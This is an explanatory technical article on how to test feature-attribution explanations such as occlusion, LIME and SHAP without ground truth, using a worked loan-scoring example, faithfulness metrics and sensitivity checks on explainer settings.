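# Validating feature-attribution explanations without ground truth: perturbation tests and hyperparameter choice

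## What a feature attribution claims, and why there is no answer key

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each input of a machine-learning model, meant to show how much each input contributed to one prediction. Attributions are among the most common products of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of complex models understandable. A doctor might see an attribution as a scan with some pixels highlighted, and a loan officer might see one as a short bar chart of scores for an applicant's details.

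A model is a function, written f, that takes a set of inputs and returns a number, such as the probability that an X-ray shows cancer. Each input is called a feature, and might be a pixel, a word, or a yes/no answer on a form. The model's prediction is the number it returns for one case. An explainer is a method that produces attributions, usually by running the model many times on altered versions of the case.

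Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, describe the kind of problem that leads people to use an explainer. A network learns to detect cancer from X-rays, some from a general hospital and some from a cancer centre that stamps the time in the corner of its images. Cancer is far more common in the stamped images, so the network may learn to read the stamp. A developer who suspects this can check without an explainer by running the network on images with and without the stamp. Attributions are meant for finding artefacts that nobody suspected, but in those cases nobody has the ground truth, which is the correct attribution to compare with the explainer's output.

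### How the common explainers compute their scores

Many explainers work by removing a feature and seeing what happens to the prediction. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fitted 26 existing methods into this scheme. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they track, and how they summarise the results as one number per feature. Most models built for four inputs will not run on three, so a removed feature usually needs a substitute. The substitute comes from a reference input (also called a baseline or background data), which is the input or set of inputs with which the explainer compares the case.

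Occlusion, the simplest version, scores a feature by how much the prediction falls when only that feature is removed. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded an image classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball was still in view, the most probable label became "tennis ball". The user has to choose what replaces the removed feature and, for images, the size of the square.

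*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME first cuts the case into parts that can be present or absent, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It then makes N copies with random parts switched off, runs the model f on each, and weights each copy by its closeness to the original, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ is the kernel width. Finally, it fits a linear formula g that minimises the weighted sum of (f(copy) − g(copy))², with at most K parts allowed a non-zero coefficient, and these coefficients are the attribution. The settings are N, σ, the distance measure, K, the random seed and the way of switching a part off. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists ways of switching parts off, which include replacing image patches with average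 pixel values, replacing values in table columns with draws from a distribution, and deleting words or replacing them with a placeholder.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players. Write v(S) for the model's score when only the features in the set S are present, and d for the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

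φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i, so φᵢ is the average gain from adding i when the features arrive in random order. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature. A popular approximation, KernelSHAP, therefore samples them and recovers the values from a weighted linear fit, much like LIME but with weights that the theory dictates. The user sets the number of samples, the reference data and the meaning of v(S). Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, give the two usual meanings. The interventional one fills the missing features with values from the data, whatever the present features happen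 to be. The observational one averages only over cases that share the values of the present features.

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, works on models that have a gradient, meaning that one can compute how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. The gradient at the case itself can mislead. Take f(x) = min(x, 1), with the input at 2 and the reference at 0. The output has risen from 0 to 1, yet at x = 2 the function is flat and its gradient is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues instead add up the gradients along the straight line from the reference input x′ to the case x:

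IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example this gives 1, as it should. The scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The settings are the reference input (a black image for photographs, an all-zero vector for text) and the number of steps used to approximate the integral. Between 20 and 300 steps usually approximated the integral to within 5%, though a translation model took up to 1,000.

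*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) averages plain gradients to reduce their fluctuations. The researchers noticed that the gradient of an image network can change sharply between pictures that look identical to a person. They added random noise to n copies of the image, computed the gradient for each copy and took the average. The method needs no reference input, only a noise level and a value for n. They preferred the maps made with noise at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little further change beyond 50 copies.

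### A loan model with two correct attributions

A small model shows how far these recipes can part. A lender scores applicants on four yes/no inputs, with 1 for yes and 0 for no: x1 is a salaried job, x2 a guarantor, x3 a clean payment record and x4 a phone line. The score is

f = 0.1 + 0.6·max(x1, x2) + 0.2·x3

and the lender approves at 0.5 or more. The term max(x1, x2) equals 1 if the applicant has a job, a guarantor or both, so the second of the two adds nothing to the first. The phone line appears nowhere in the formula. One applicant has all four, scores 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.9 and gets the loan. The reference input is all zeros, a person with none of the four, who scores 0.1.

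Occlusion removes one feature at a time. Without the job, the guarantor keeps the maximum at 1 and the score stays at 0.9, so the job gets 0. The guarantor gets 0 for the same reason. Without the clean record, the score falls by 0.2 to 0.7. Removing the phone line doesn't change the score. The attribution is (0, 0, 0.2, 0).

The Shapley value of the job takes more work, because the job can join any of eight sets of other features:

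| Features already present | Score without the job | Score with the job | Gain | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1/4 |
| x3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/12 |
| x4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1/12 |
| x3, x4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/12 |
| x2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 1/12 |
| x2, x3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1/12 |
| x2, x4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 1/12 |
| x2, x3, x4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1/4 |

The gain is 0.6 whenever the guarantor is absent, and the weights of those four rows add up to 1/2, so the job gets 0.3. The job and the guarantor are interchangeable in the formula, so the guarantor also gets 0.3. The clean record adds 0.2 to every set and gets 0.2, and the phone line adds nothing and gets 0. The attribution is (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0), which sums to 0.8, the whole gap between the applicant and the reference input. The occlusion scores sum to 0.2 and leave 0.6 unassigned.

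There is no slip in either calculation, and the rankings clash. Occlusion puts the clean payment record first and scores everything else at zero. The Shapley values put it third, behind two features that occlusion treats as no more use than the phone line. (LIME can come close to either list, depending on its kernel width.)

### Why knowing the formula does not settle it

The two explainers disagree even though the whole formula is known, because they answer different questions. The job's occlusion score is how much the model's output would fall if this applicant lost the job and nothing else changed, which is zero. Its Shapley value is its share of the 0.8 when that total is divided among the four features by averaging over every order in which they can be added. The occlusion score suits an applicant worried about losing the job, but it is a poor guide for an auditor who wants to know what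 the lender rewards, because it hides the largest term in the model.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among attributions that take the form of a sum over features, only Shapley values have three properties together: the scores add up to the prediction, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. If an attribution must have these properties, Shapley values are the answer key. But the proof takes v(S) as given, and v(S) is a choice. Suppose that, in the lender's records, the people with a phone line are exactly the people with a salaried job. Under the observational meaning of v(S), learning that someone has a phone line raises the expected score just as much as learning about the job, so the phone line earns the same credit as the job. Under the interventional meaning, it earns zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local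 Additive Feature Attribution*, report that some researchers object that the observational version confuses association with causation, while others object that the interventional version runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur.

Reasonable requirements also do not all lead to Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2), with the reference at (0, 0) and the case at (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change in output to x1, the smaller input, while Shapley values assign half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues favour their own method on other grounds but call a preference between these two results "somewhat subjective".

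Changing the reference input can have the same effect even when the method stays the same. Sarpong and Commey work through f = x1·x2 at the point (1, 1). From the reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input 1/2. From (1, 0), it gives 0 to x1 and 1 to x2, because only x2 changes between the two points. They call this disagreement without error, and they argue that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed. Explanations also disagree outside toy functions. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six explainers on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

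Attribution is ill-posed, but some attributions are still wrong. Zhou and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP define attribution differently, and that both would be plainly wrong if they highlighted features that the model ignores completely. This criterion needs care, because the phone line can receive credit under the observational definition even though the lender's formula doesn't use it. But a user who wants to know what the formula uses can reject any list that puts the phone line first.

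A real model's formula doesn't help either, because nobody can read it. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf beneath the insect. The attribution may be wrong, or the network may use leaves to recognise butterflies. The researchers report that no empirical evaluation they could think of could distinguish a model's errors from the attribution method's errors, which is why they argued from axioms.

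### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Agreement with human judgement cannot replace ground truth, because it measures the wrong property. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, from plausibility, how convincing it is to people. Scoring an explainer against the words or pixels that people mark as important measures plausibility, since the marks record what people think is relevant. If people could tell which explanations were faithful, they would already understand the model and would not need the explainer.

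A text classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained shows how human annotations can fail as a substitute for ground truth. It sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME attributed one of its predictions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. That attribution is believable because "Posting" appears in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. But no annotator would mark "Posting" as evidence of atheism, so scoring against human annotations would penalize an explainer that revealed the classifier's reliance on a mail header and reward one that highlighted "God".

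Some of the best-known explainers were introduced with evidence of this kind. Lundberg and Lee told 52 people a story about three men who earn money according to the best score any of them achieves. The men score 5, 4 and 0, and earn five dollars. Shapley values split the money 3, 2 and 0. When asked to divide the credit, people agreed with SHAP much more than with the rival methods. The payment rule takes a maximum, like the lender's max(x1, x2), and the study is decent evidence about how people like to share credit. But the participants knew the rule from the start, so the study could not show whether SHAP uncovers a rule that nobody knows.

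Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that they had no ground truth for a quantitative evaluation, so they inspected 200 random images and judged whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. SmoothGrad's maps looked more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. They also conceded that the scattered pixels in the noisier maps might accurately show what the network uses. Zhou and colleagues raise the same doubt, noting that nobody has established that a correct map should be smooth.

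Usefulness is a third quality, and it does not guarantee faithfulness either. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility, whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, as separate from the other two. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misstated what the model had used. That might be good enough for a product team, but Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible, unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who reads the explanation of a reoffending score as the model's actual reasons.

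### Testing an attribution through its consequences

We can still treat an attribution as a hypothesis. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a heat map as a set of claims about which parts of the input matter more to the model's decision. If those claims are correct, erasing the highlighted words should change the prediction, and erasing the faint words should leave it unchanged. An auditor can check both by running the model, without knowing the correct attribution.

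If a prediction drawn from an attribution fails, that counts against the attribution, at least under the interpretation that produced the prediction. A successful prediction is weaker evidence in its favor, because a different set of scores may imply the same result. Jacovi and Goldberg add that every explanation simplifies the model and so will fail somewhere, which means there is little point in searching for a single counter-example. They recommend measuring how faithful an explainer is, and for which models and inputs.

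Two runs of the loan model illustrate the method and show that the result depends on how the attribution is read. Removing the applicant's job leaves the score at 0.9, which refutes the reading that the job's Shapley value of 0.3 is how much the score would fall without the job. Removing both the job and the guarantor lowers the score to 0.3, and the lender declines the application. Occlusion gives each of these features a zero, so the second run refutes the reading that neither matters.

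## State what the explanation claims before testing it

An auditor might interpret an attribution as an estimate of how far the prediction will move when features change, as a ranking of the features, or only as a way to identify the two that matter most. Each interpretation requires a different test. Researchers have published all of these tests as measures of faithfulness, but the same attribution can pass one and fail another. An auditor therefore has to choose an interpretation, and be able to defend it, before running any tests.

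Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, searched the literature up to January 2025 and found 362 publications that proposed a new or modified way of scoring explanations automatically. They counted more than 400 metrics, compared with 10 to 90 in earlier surveys, and sorted them into 41 groups. Eighteen groups measure fidelity, their word for faithfulness, and three more partly measure it. They found no generally accepted way to measure fidelity, and few metrics with a threshold that separates a good explanation from a bad one.

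### Three formulas and what each one tests

Infidelity, a measure from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treats the scores as quantities:

infidelity = E[ ( Σᵢ Iᵢφᵢ − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )² ]

Here φ is the attribution, x is the case, and I is a random change to the case, drawn from a distribution the tester chooses. The sum is the fall in output that the attribution predicts, and the square bracket is the model's actual fall. E averages the squared gap between them over many changes, and a lower average is better. In the loan model, all the applicant's features are 1 and a removed feature becomes 0, so the predicted fall is the sum of the removed features' scores. The claim being tested is that these scores add up to the effect of removing the features together.

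DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text classifiers, proposed two measures that ignore the size of the scores and use only the set R of features that the explanation selects:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Comprehensiveness tests the claim that the prediction depends on the selected features, so a large fall is good. Sufficiency tests the claim that these features are enough to produce the prediction, so a small fall is good. To choose the selected features, R, from a list of scores, DeYoung and colleagues took the top k words, where k was the average number of words that human annotators marked in that dataset. They also computed results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged them.

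Researchers disagree about what comprehensiveness detects. DeYoung and colleagues say it tests whether the explanation selected everything the prediction needed, which makes it a check for omissions. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, describe it as a check for false positives, meaning listed features that the model doesn't really use, and say that sufficiency detects omissions. The loan model supports the first description. If an explanation lists only the applicant's job, comprehensiveness is 0, because the guarantor keeps the model's score at 0.9 when the job is removed. The explanation fails because it omits the guarantor, even though it contains no false positive. Adding a false positive, the phone line, to a list of the job and the guarantor leaves comprehensiveness at 0.6. A false positive lowers comprehensiveness only when it takes one of the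 k places that a useful feature could have had.

Subhash and colleagues also write both formulas with absolute values, so a removal that raises the score counts in favour of the explanation, whereas the original formulas count it against the explanation.

### Opposite verdicts on the loan model

The two attributions of the loan decision were (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0) from Shapley values and (0, 0, 0.2, 0) from occlusion. We set k = 2, replace removed features with zero, and break ties in favour of the lower-numbered feature. The top two features by Shapley value are the job and the guarantor (x1, x2). The top two by occlusion are the clean payment record and, by the tie rule, the job (x3, x1). In the last row of the table, we break the occlusion tie in favour of the phone line instead.

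| Top two features | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley: x1, x2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Occlusion: x3, x1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Occlusion, other tie-break: x3, x4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Comprehensiveness ranks the Shapley pair (the job and the guarantor) first, and sufficiency ranks the occlusion pair (the job and the payment record) first. Both rankings are reasonable, since the Shapley pair is more useful for learning what would make this application fail and the occlusion pair for learning which documents would have been enough. The job and the payment record give the full 0.9 without any guarantor.

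The disagreement disappears in the last row, where the Shapley pair wins on both measures. Nothing about the model or the occlusion scores has changed. Occlusion gave x1, x2 and x4 the same score of zero, and the tester's rule for choosing among them decided the result. Tie-breaking is therefore a test setting, like k and the replacement value. (With k = 1 and the original tie rule, both verdicts flip: comprehensiveness favours occlusion by 0.2 to 0, and sufficiency favours Shapley by 0.2 to 0.6.)

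Infidelity needs neither k nor a tie rule, but the tester still has to say how many features change at once. Averaged over every group of a given size, the results for the loan model are:

| Features removed together | Infidelity of occlusion | Infidelity of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0 |

In the example, occlusion scores perfectly when features are removed one at a time, and Shapley values do when all features are removed at once. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that, among all possible attributions, occlusion has the lowest infidelity for single removals, and Shapley values have the lowest for random groups drawn with the weights that KernelSHAP uses. For a single jump to the reference input, any attribution whose scores add up to the whole change in output is optimal. An auditor's choice of the distribution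 of changes therefore largely determines which attribution method scores best.

The result also depends on how the comparisons are scored. DFKI, the German AI research centre that maintains an online catalogue of these metrics, lists several metrics related to infidelity that replace the squared error with a Pearson correlation between predicted and observed changes. The correlation is high when the predicted changes rise and fall with the observed ones, whatever their scale. For the loan model, removing features in pairs gives Shapley values and occlusion the same squared error, 0.06. Over the same six pairs, the correlation is 0.71 for Shapley values and 0 for occlusion.

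A fourth reading uses only the order of the scores. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), an explanation passes if changing its top feature moves the prediction more than changing its bottom feature. For the loan applicant, occlusion passes this test but the Shapley list fails, because removing either the job or the phone line leaves the prediction unchanged.

These reversals also occur with trained models. DeYoung and colleagues scored several explainers, including plain gradients and attention weights (the weights a network uses internally to combine words), on seven text datasets. Gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness in all seven. Attention beat gradients on sufficiency in five, including film reviews (0.097 against 0.112) and fact-checking (0.122 against 0.136). Those five gaps are small, and some may be ties. Even so, a team's choice of explainer could have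 depended on which measure it reported.

### Where the disagreement comes from

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each contradict the other two. The proof uses only one model with four yes/no features, one case and three attributions. The model scores the case at 20, and removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity is averaged over those single removals. Comprehensiveness removes the two top-ranked features (k = 2), and sufficiency keeps only those two.

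| Attribution | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1, 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2, 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each criterion. The one that exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature scores worst on the other two. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score. Dividing all the numbers by 20 turns the scores into probabilities without changing the rankings. The proof shows that such conflicts can happen, but not how often they do in practice.

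To explain the conflicts, Shanklin and colleagues break a criterion into three components. The first is the set of comparisons, meaning the altered inputs that the tester sets beside the original case. The second is the assessment rule, which determines what model response counts in the explanation's favour. The third is the aggregation rule, which combines many assessments into one number, usually by averaging. They rewrite eight published criteria in this form and recover each one's rankings exactly. Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve share an assessment rule and an average, and differ only in their comparisons. The first removes one set of features, and the second removes a series of increasingly large sets.

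The eight fall into three families. Some test whether the scores predict or track changes in output, as infidelity does. Others test whether disturbing the selected features changes the output, as comprehensiveness does. The rest test whether the selected features can support the prediction on their own, or whether the unselected ones can change without affecting it.

### What a loan refusal has to explain

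If the formulas don't determine which family to use, the purpose of the explanation might. Shanklin and colleagues test this idea on adverse action notices, which US creditors must send when they refuse credit or make certain unfavourable changes to an account. Since the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a notice has had to state the "principal reasons" for the decision. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these reasons to be faithful, in that they must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the statute and the official interpretation still stand.

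Their case is a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares.

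The setting gives good grounds for choosing one reference input over another. A notice explains why the creditor refused an application instead of approving it, so the comparison should be with someone who qualified. Notices are also meant to teach applicants where they fell short, which favours a reference profile near the cut-off over one far above it. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a profile, but the researchers' own illustration uses a favourable one, at the 75th percentile of every predictor. The case for a reference near the cut-off rests mostly on the purpose of the notice, because the regulation alone would not rule out the favourable profile. The regulation's official interpretation gives two example methods, one comparing the applicant with people at or just above the passing score and the other with all applicants.

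How to treat interactions between features remains open. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high credit utilisation together add 4 to the model's risk score (in log-odds, a scale for probabilities), though neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the 4 equally between history and utilisation, so a notice with room for two reasons would list the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the utilisation would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the utilisation figure were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it.

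Ranking factors by their individual effects would fix this case but fail when the penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Each factor would then get zero, just as the job and the guarantor did under occlusion. The law requires the principal reasons but doesn't specify how to divide an effect that two reasons share, so it doesn't settle which of the two methods to use.

### Whether one criterion is right

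One could reply that faithfulness is a single property and the criteria disagree because most of them measure it badly. The remedy would then be better measurement. There is some evidence that current measurement is poor. Sarpong and Commey cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found that popular faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly and that some depend heavily on undocumented hyperparameters. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree.

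But measurement error cannot explain why the criteria disagree on the loan model, because every number in its tables is exact. They disagree because "the prediction needs these features" can be true when "these features are enough" is false, and vice versa. Shanklin and colleagues make the same point about their eight criteria. They conclude that faithfulness requires an accurate claim about the model but leaves open which claim. If that is right, averaging comprehensiveness with sufficiency would make both results less clear.

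Different users need different claims. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs every listed feature to change the outcome. The scientist can weed out a few irrelevant features, but a missing one would be a bigger problem.

Letting the intended use determine the criterion carries a risk, because a company could choose whichever criterion its explainer passes. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) criticises a similar practice in research, where developers trained part of a recent explainer on the metric they then used to evaluate it. The intended use can also leave some choices open. For the loan refusals, it determined the reference but not how to treat interactions.

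An explanation's intended use arguably determines which claim to test, and that claim sharply narrows the criteria. An auditor who wants to know whether the listed features were enough should not report comprehensiveness as the main result. If the use is compatible with two claims, the auditor should test both and publish both results. The results may well agree. When Kavak and Wachinger compared 15 explainers on nine metrics, the best one ranked first on seven and second on the other two.

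### What to write down before the test

Four entries are enough, and an auditor should date them before seeing any results. The examples are for the approved loan applicant.

1. The claim, as a sentence that could turn out false: "Without its two top-ranked features, this application would have failed."
2. The comparison: which features change, how many at once, and what replaces them. Here the top two go to zero together and the other two stay as they are.
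3. The criterion, with its settings: comprehensiveness, k = 2, ties broken by feature number. If there are many cases, say how their results combine.
4. The pass mark. The lender's cut-off supplies one here: the score must fall below 0.5, which means comprehensiveness above 0.4. The Shapley pair passes with 0.6 and the occlusion pair fails with 0.2. Where no natural cut-off exists, Dembinsky and colleagues suggest comparing the result with a random explanation. A random pair of features averages 0.2 on comprehensiveness in this model, so the occlusion pair does no better than chance.

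## Vary the explainer's settings and compare the explanations

The occlusion scores and Shapley values of the loan model are exact because its four yes/no features leave few enough cases to work through by hand. An explainer for a real model usually has to sample, and someone has to choose its random seed, sample count, reference input and other settings or leave them at their defaults. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant whom a credit model rejects with high confidence. In one SHAP run, the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In a second run on the same model and applicant, they were savings, checking account and credit history.

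An auditor who receives only one of these lists cannot know about the other. Rerunning the explainer with different settings shows which parts of the list stay the same, and it requires no ground truth.

### How to run the test

The first step is to list every setting, including the software's defaults. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) compared KernelSHAP with LIME on US census records, pointed out two defaults that are easy to miss, and switched both off. The standard LIME library sorts each continuous feature's values into quarters before fitting its formula. The KernelSHAP library selects features, which can turn small scores into exact zeros.

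The next step is to choose a range for each setting before looking at any explanation. A range is defensible if a competent user might have picked any value in it, such as the software's default, a value from published work, or any random seed. Every explainer would look unstable if the range included absurd values, and stable if it contained only the default.

The next step is to vary one setting at a time and compare each explanation with the default one. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) was the first systematic study of this kind. It used 1,735 photographs that four image classifiers all labelled correctly. The classifiers were two standard networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and a "robust" version of each, trained to ignore small malicious changes to pixels. For LIME, the researchers compared one seed with four others, and 500 samples with 1,000. For occlusion, they compared a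 square 29 pixels wide with squares of 5, 17, 41 and 53 pixels. For SmoothGrad, they compared 50 noisy copies with 100, 200, 500 and 800.

Finally, the settings interact, so an auditor should vary them jointly. Changing one at a time can miss interactions such as the one between LIME's kernel width and sample count. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) note in *Green LIME* that many of LIME's altered copies lie so far from the original that their weight is barely above zero. A narrower kernel leaves even fewer copies with meaningful weight, so a sample that is large enough at one width may be too small at another. Testing every combination of three widths, three sample counts and ten seeds takes 90 explanations per case, so an auditor with a slow model may have to limit the joint sweep to a few cases.

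### Measuring how far two explanations differ

When explanations are short lists of top features, the natural measure of their agreement is top-k overlap. Some researchers divide the number of shared features by k, and others use the Jaccard index, which divides it by the number of distinct features across both lists. Two top-three lists that share two features score 2/3 by the first method and 2/4 by the Jaccard index. Spearman's rank correlation is the better choice for comparing the order of all the features.

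Images need a measure that takes position into account. The usual choice is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two heat maps one small window at a time:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / [ (μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂) ]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average scores in the window on each map, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances, σ₁₂ is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The result is 1 for identical maps.

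These measures can give very different results for the same pair of runs. When Hwang and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between two lists of SHAP scores, almost no pair differed by more than their random benchmark. When they compared the top three features, up to 49% of the pairs did, because small shifts can reorder features with similar scores. A measure based on the edges in a heat map can instead overstate similarity. Bansal and colleagues found that LIME's maps were very similar across seeds by this measure, probably because LIME cuts the image into the same patches each time, so the outlines match even when the scores differ.

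Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, defined two indices for repeated LIME runs under identical settings. Each goes from 0 to 100, and higher is more stable. Suppose every run selects p features, and write Fₐ for the set that run a selects. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average overlap between two runs:

VSI = 100 × the average, over all pairs of runs a and b, of |Fₐ ∩ F_b| / p

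If three runs on the loan model select {job, guarantor}, {job, guarantor} and {job, payment record}, the three pairs of runs share 2/2, 1/2 and 1/2 of their features. The VSI is the average of these overlaps as a percentage, which is 67.

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures whether a feature keeps the same coefficient across runs. Each run that selects a feature gives a 95% confidence interval for that feature's coefficient (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors). The feature's score is the share of pairs of these intervals that overlap, and the CSI is the average score over the features, times 100.

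Visani and colleagues tried both indices on a credit model with 20 features, built from about 56,000 Italian loan application records. They ran LIME ten times on one applicant and kept seven features per explanation. Both indices were high with well-chosen settings, but each run produced a different explanation when the kernel width and coefficient penalty were poorly chosen. Running LIME ten times and calculating the indices took about ten seconds on a laptop.

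Neither index is a percentage of correctness, or even quite a percentage of stability. Two random selections of seven features from 20 share 2.45 on average, so chance alone gives an average VSI of 35. If the explanation keeps every feature, the VSI is automatically 100. Wide confidence intervals overlap easily, so a noisy explainer can get a high CSI even when its coefficients vary a lot. The spread of the coefficients is therefore also worth checking.

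### Three kinds of setting

A changed explanation is bad news for some settings and expected for others:

| Kind of setting | Examples | What a changed explanation means | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | seed, number of samples, integration steps | the calculation has not settled | compute more and run again |
| Scope | kernel width, patch size | the explanation covers a larger or smaller neighbourhood | report the setting with the result |
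| Reference input | black image, all-zero applicant, background data | the explanation compares the case with something else | choose the comparison that the use requires |

A single overall "sensitivity" score that mixes the three would be hard to act on, because buying more computing power cures only numerical instability.

### Numerical settings should converge

Suppose we estimate the loan applicant's Shapley values from random orders of the four features instead of all 24 orders. In each order, whichever of the job and the guarantor comes first is credited with 0.6 and the other with 0, while the payment record is always credited with 0.2. The payment record displaces the job or the guarantor from the top two in 34% of runs with ten random orders, but in about one run in a thousand with 100.

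The job and the guarantor have equal true values, so chance decides which comes first, however large the sample. An auditor should report such features as tied. If two runs disagree about anything else, at least one of them differs noticeably from the result that unlimited computation would give, and the auditor should increase the sample until they agree. Fixing the random seed only hides the disagreement. Stadler and colleagues point out that a feature can even appear to raise the prediction in one LIME run and lower it in the next.

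Integrated Gradients has a built-in check on its number of steps, since its scores should add up to f(x) − f(x′). The same check is useless for KernelSHAP because the fitting procedure forces the sum to be correct. In Patel's 3,240 KernelSHAP explanations, the sum was correct to about 15 decimal places, but the individual scores still changed with the seed.

The explanations changed little between runs. Patel explained a random forest's predictions for 120 people, using 1,500 sets of features per explanation for KernelSHAP and 5,000 altered copies for LIME. Between two seeds, the score for age typically changed by 0.0009 of the total attribution for KernelSHAP and 0.0044 for LIME, and the top three features usually stayed the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that TreeSHAP, an exact method for models made of decision trees, gave identical output in ten runs. KernelSHAP's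 scores had a variance of 0.007 between runs, compared with 0.145 between different models.

Patel's main recommendation is to use the change between plain reruns as a noise floor, and to compare every other change with it. The experiment was to replace each person's age with the midpoint of an age band, under six banding schemes, while keeping the forest itself fixed. KernelSHAP's score for age moved by between 2.4 and 59 times its noise floor. LIME's score moved in all six schemes too, but it exceeded the floor in only two of them. Without the floor, a researcher would have reported the other four as effects of the banding. (They may still be real, because Patel used the same seed on both sides of each comparison, which removes most of the noise from the effect but not from the floor.)

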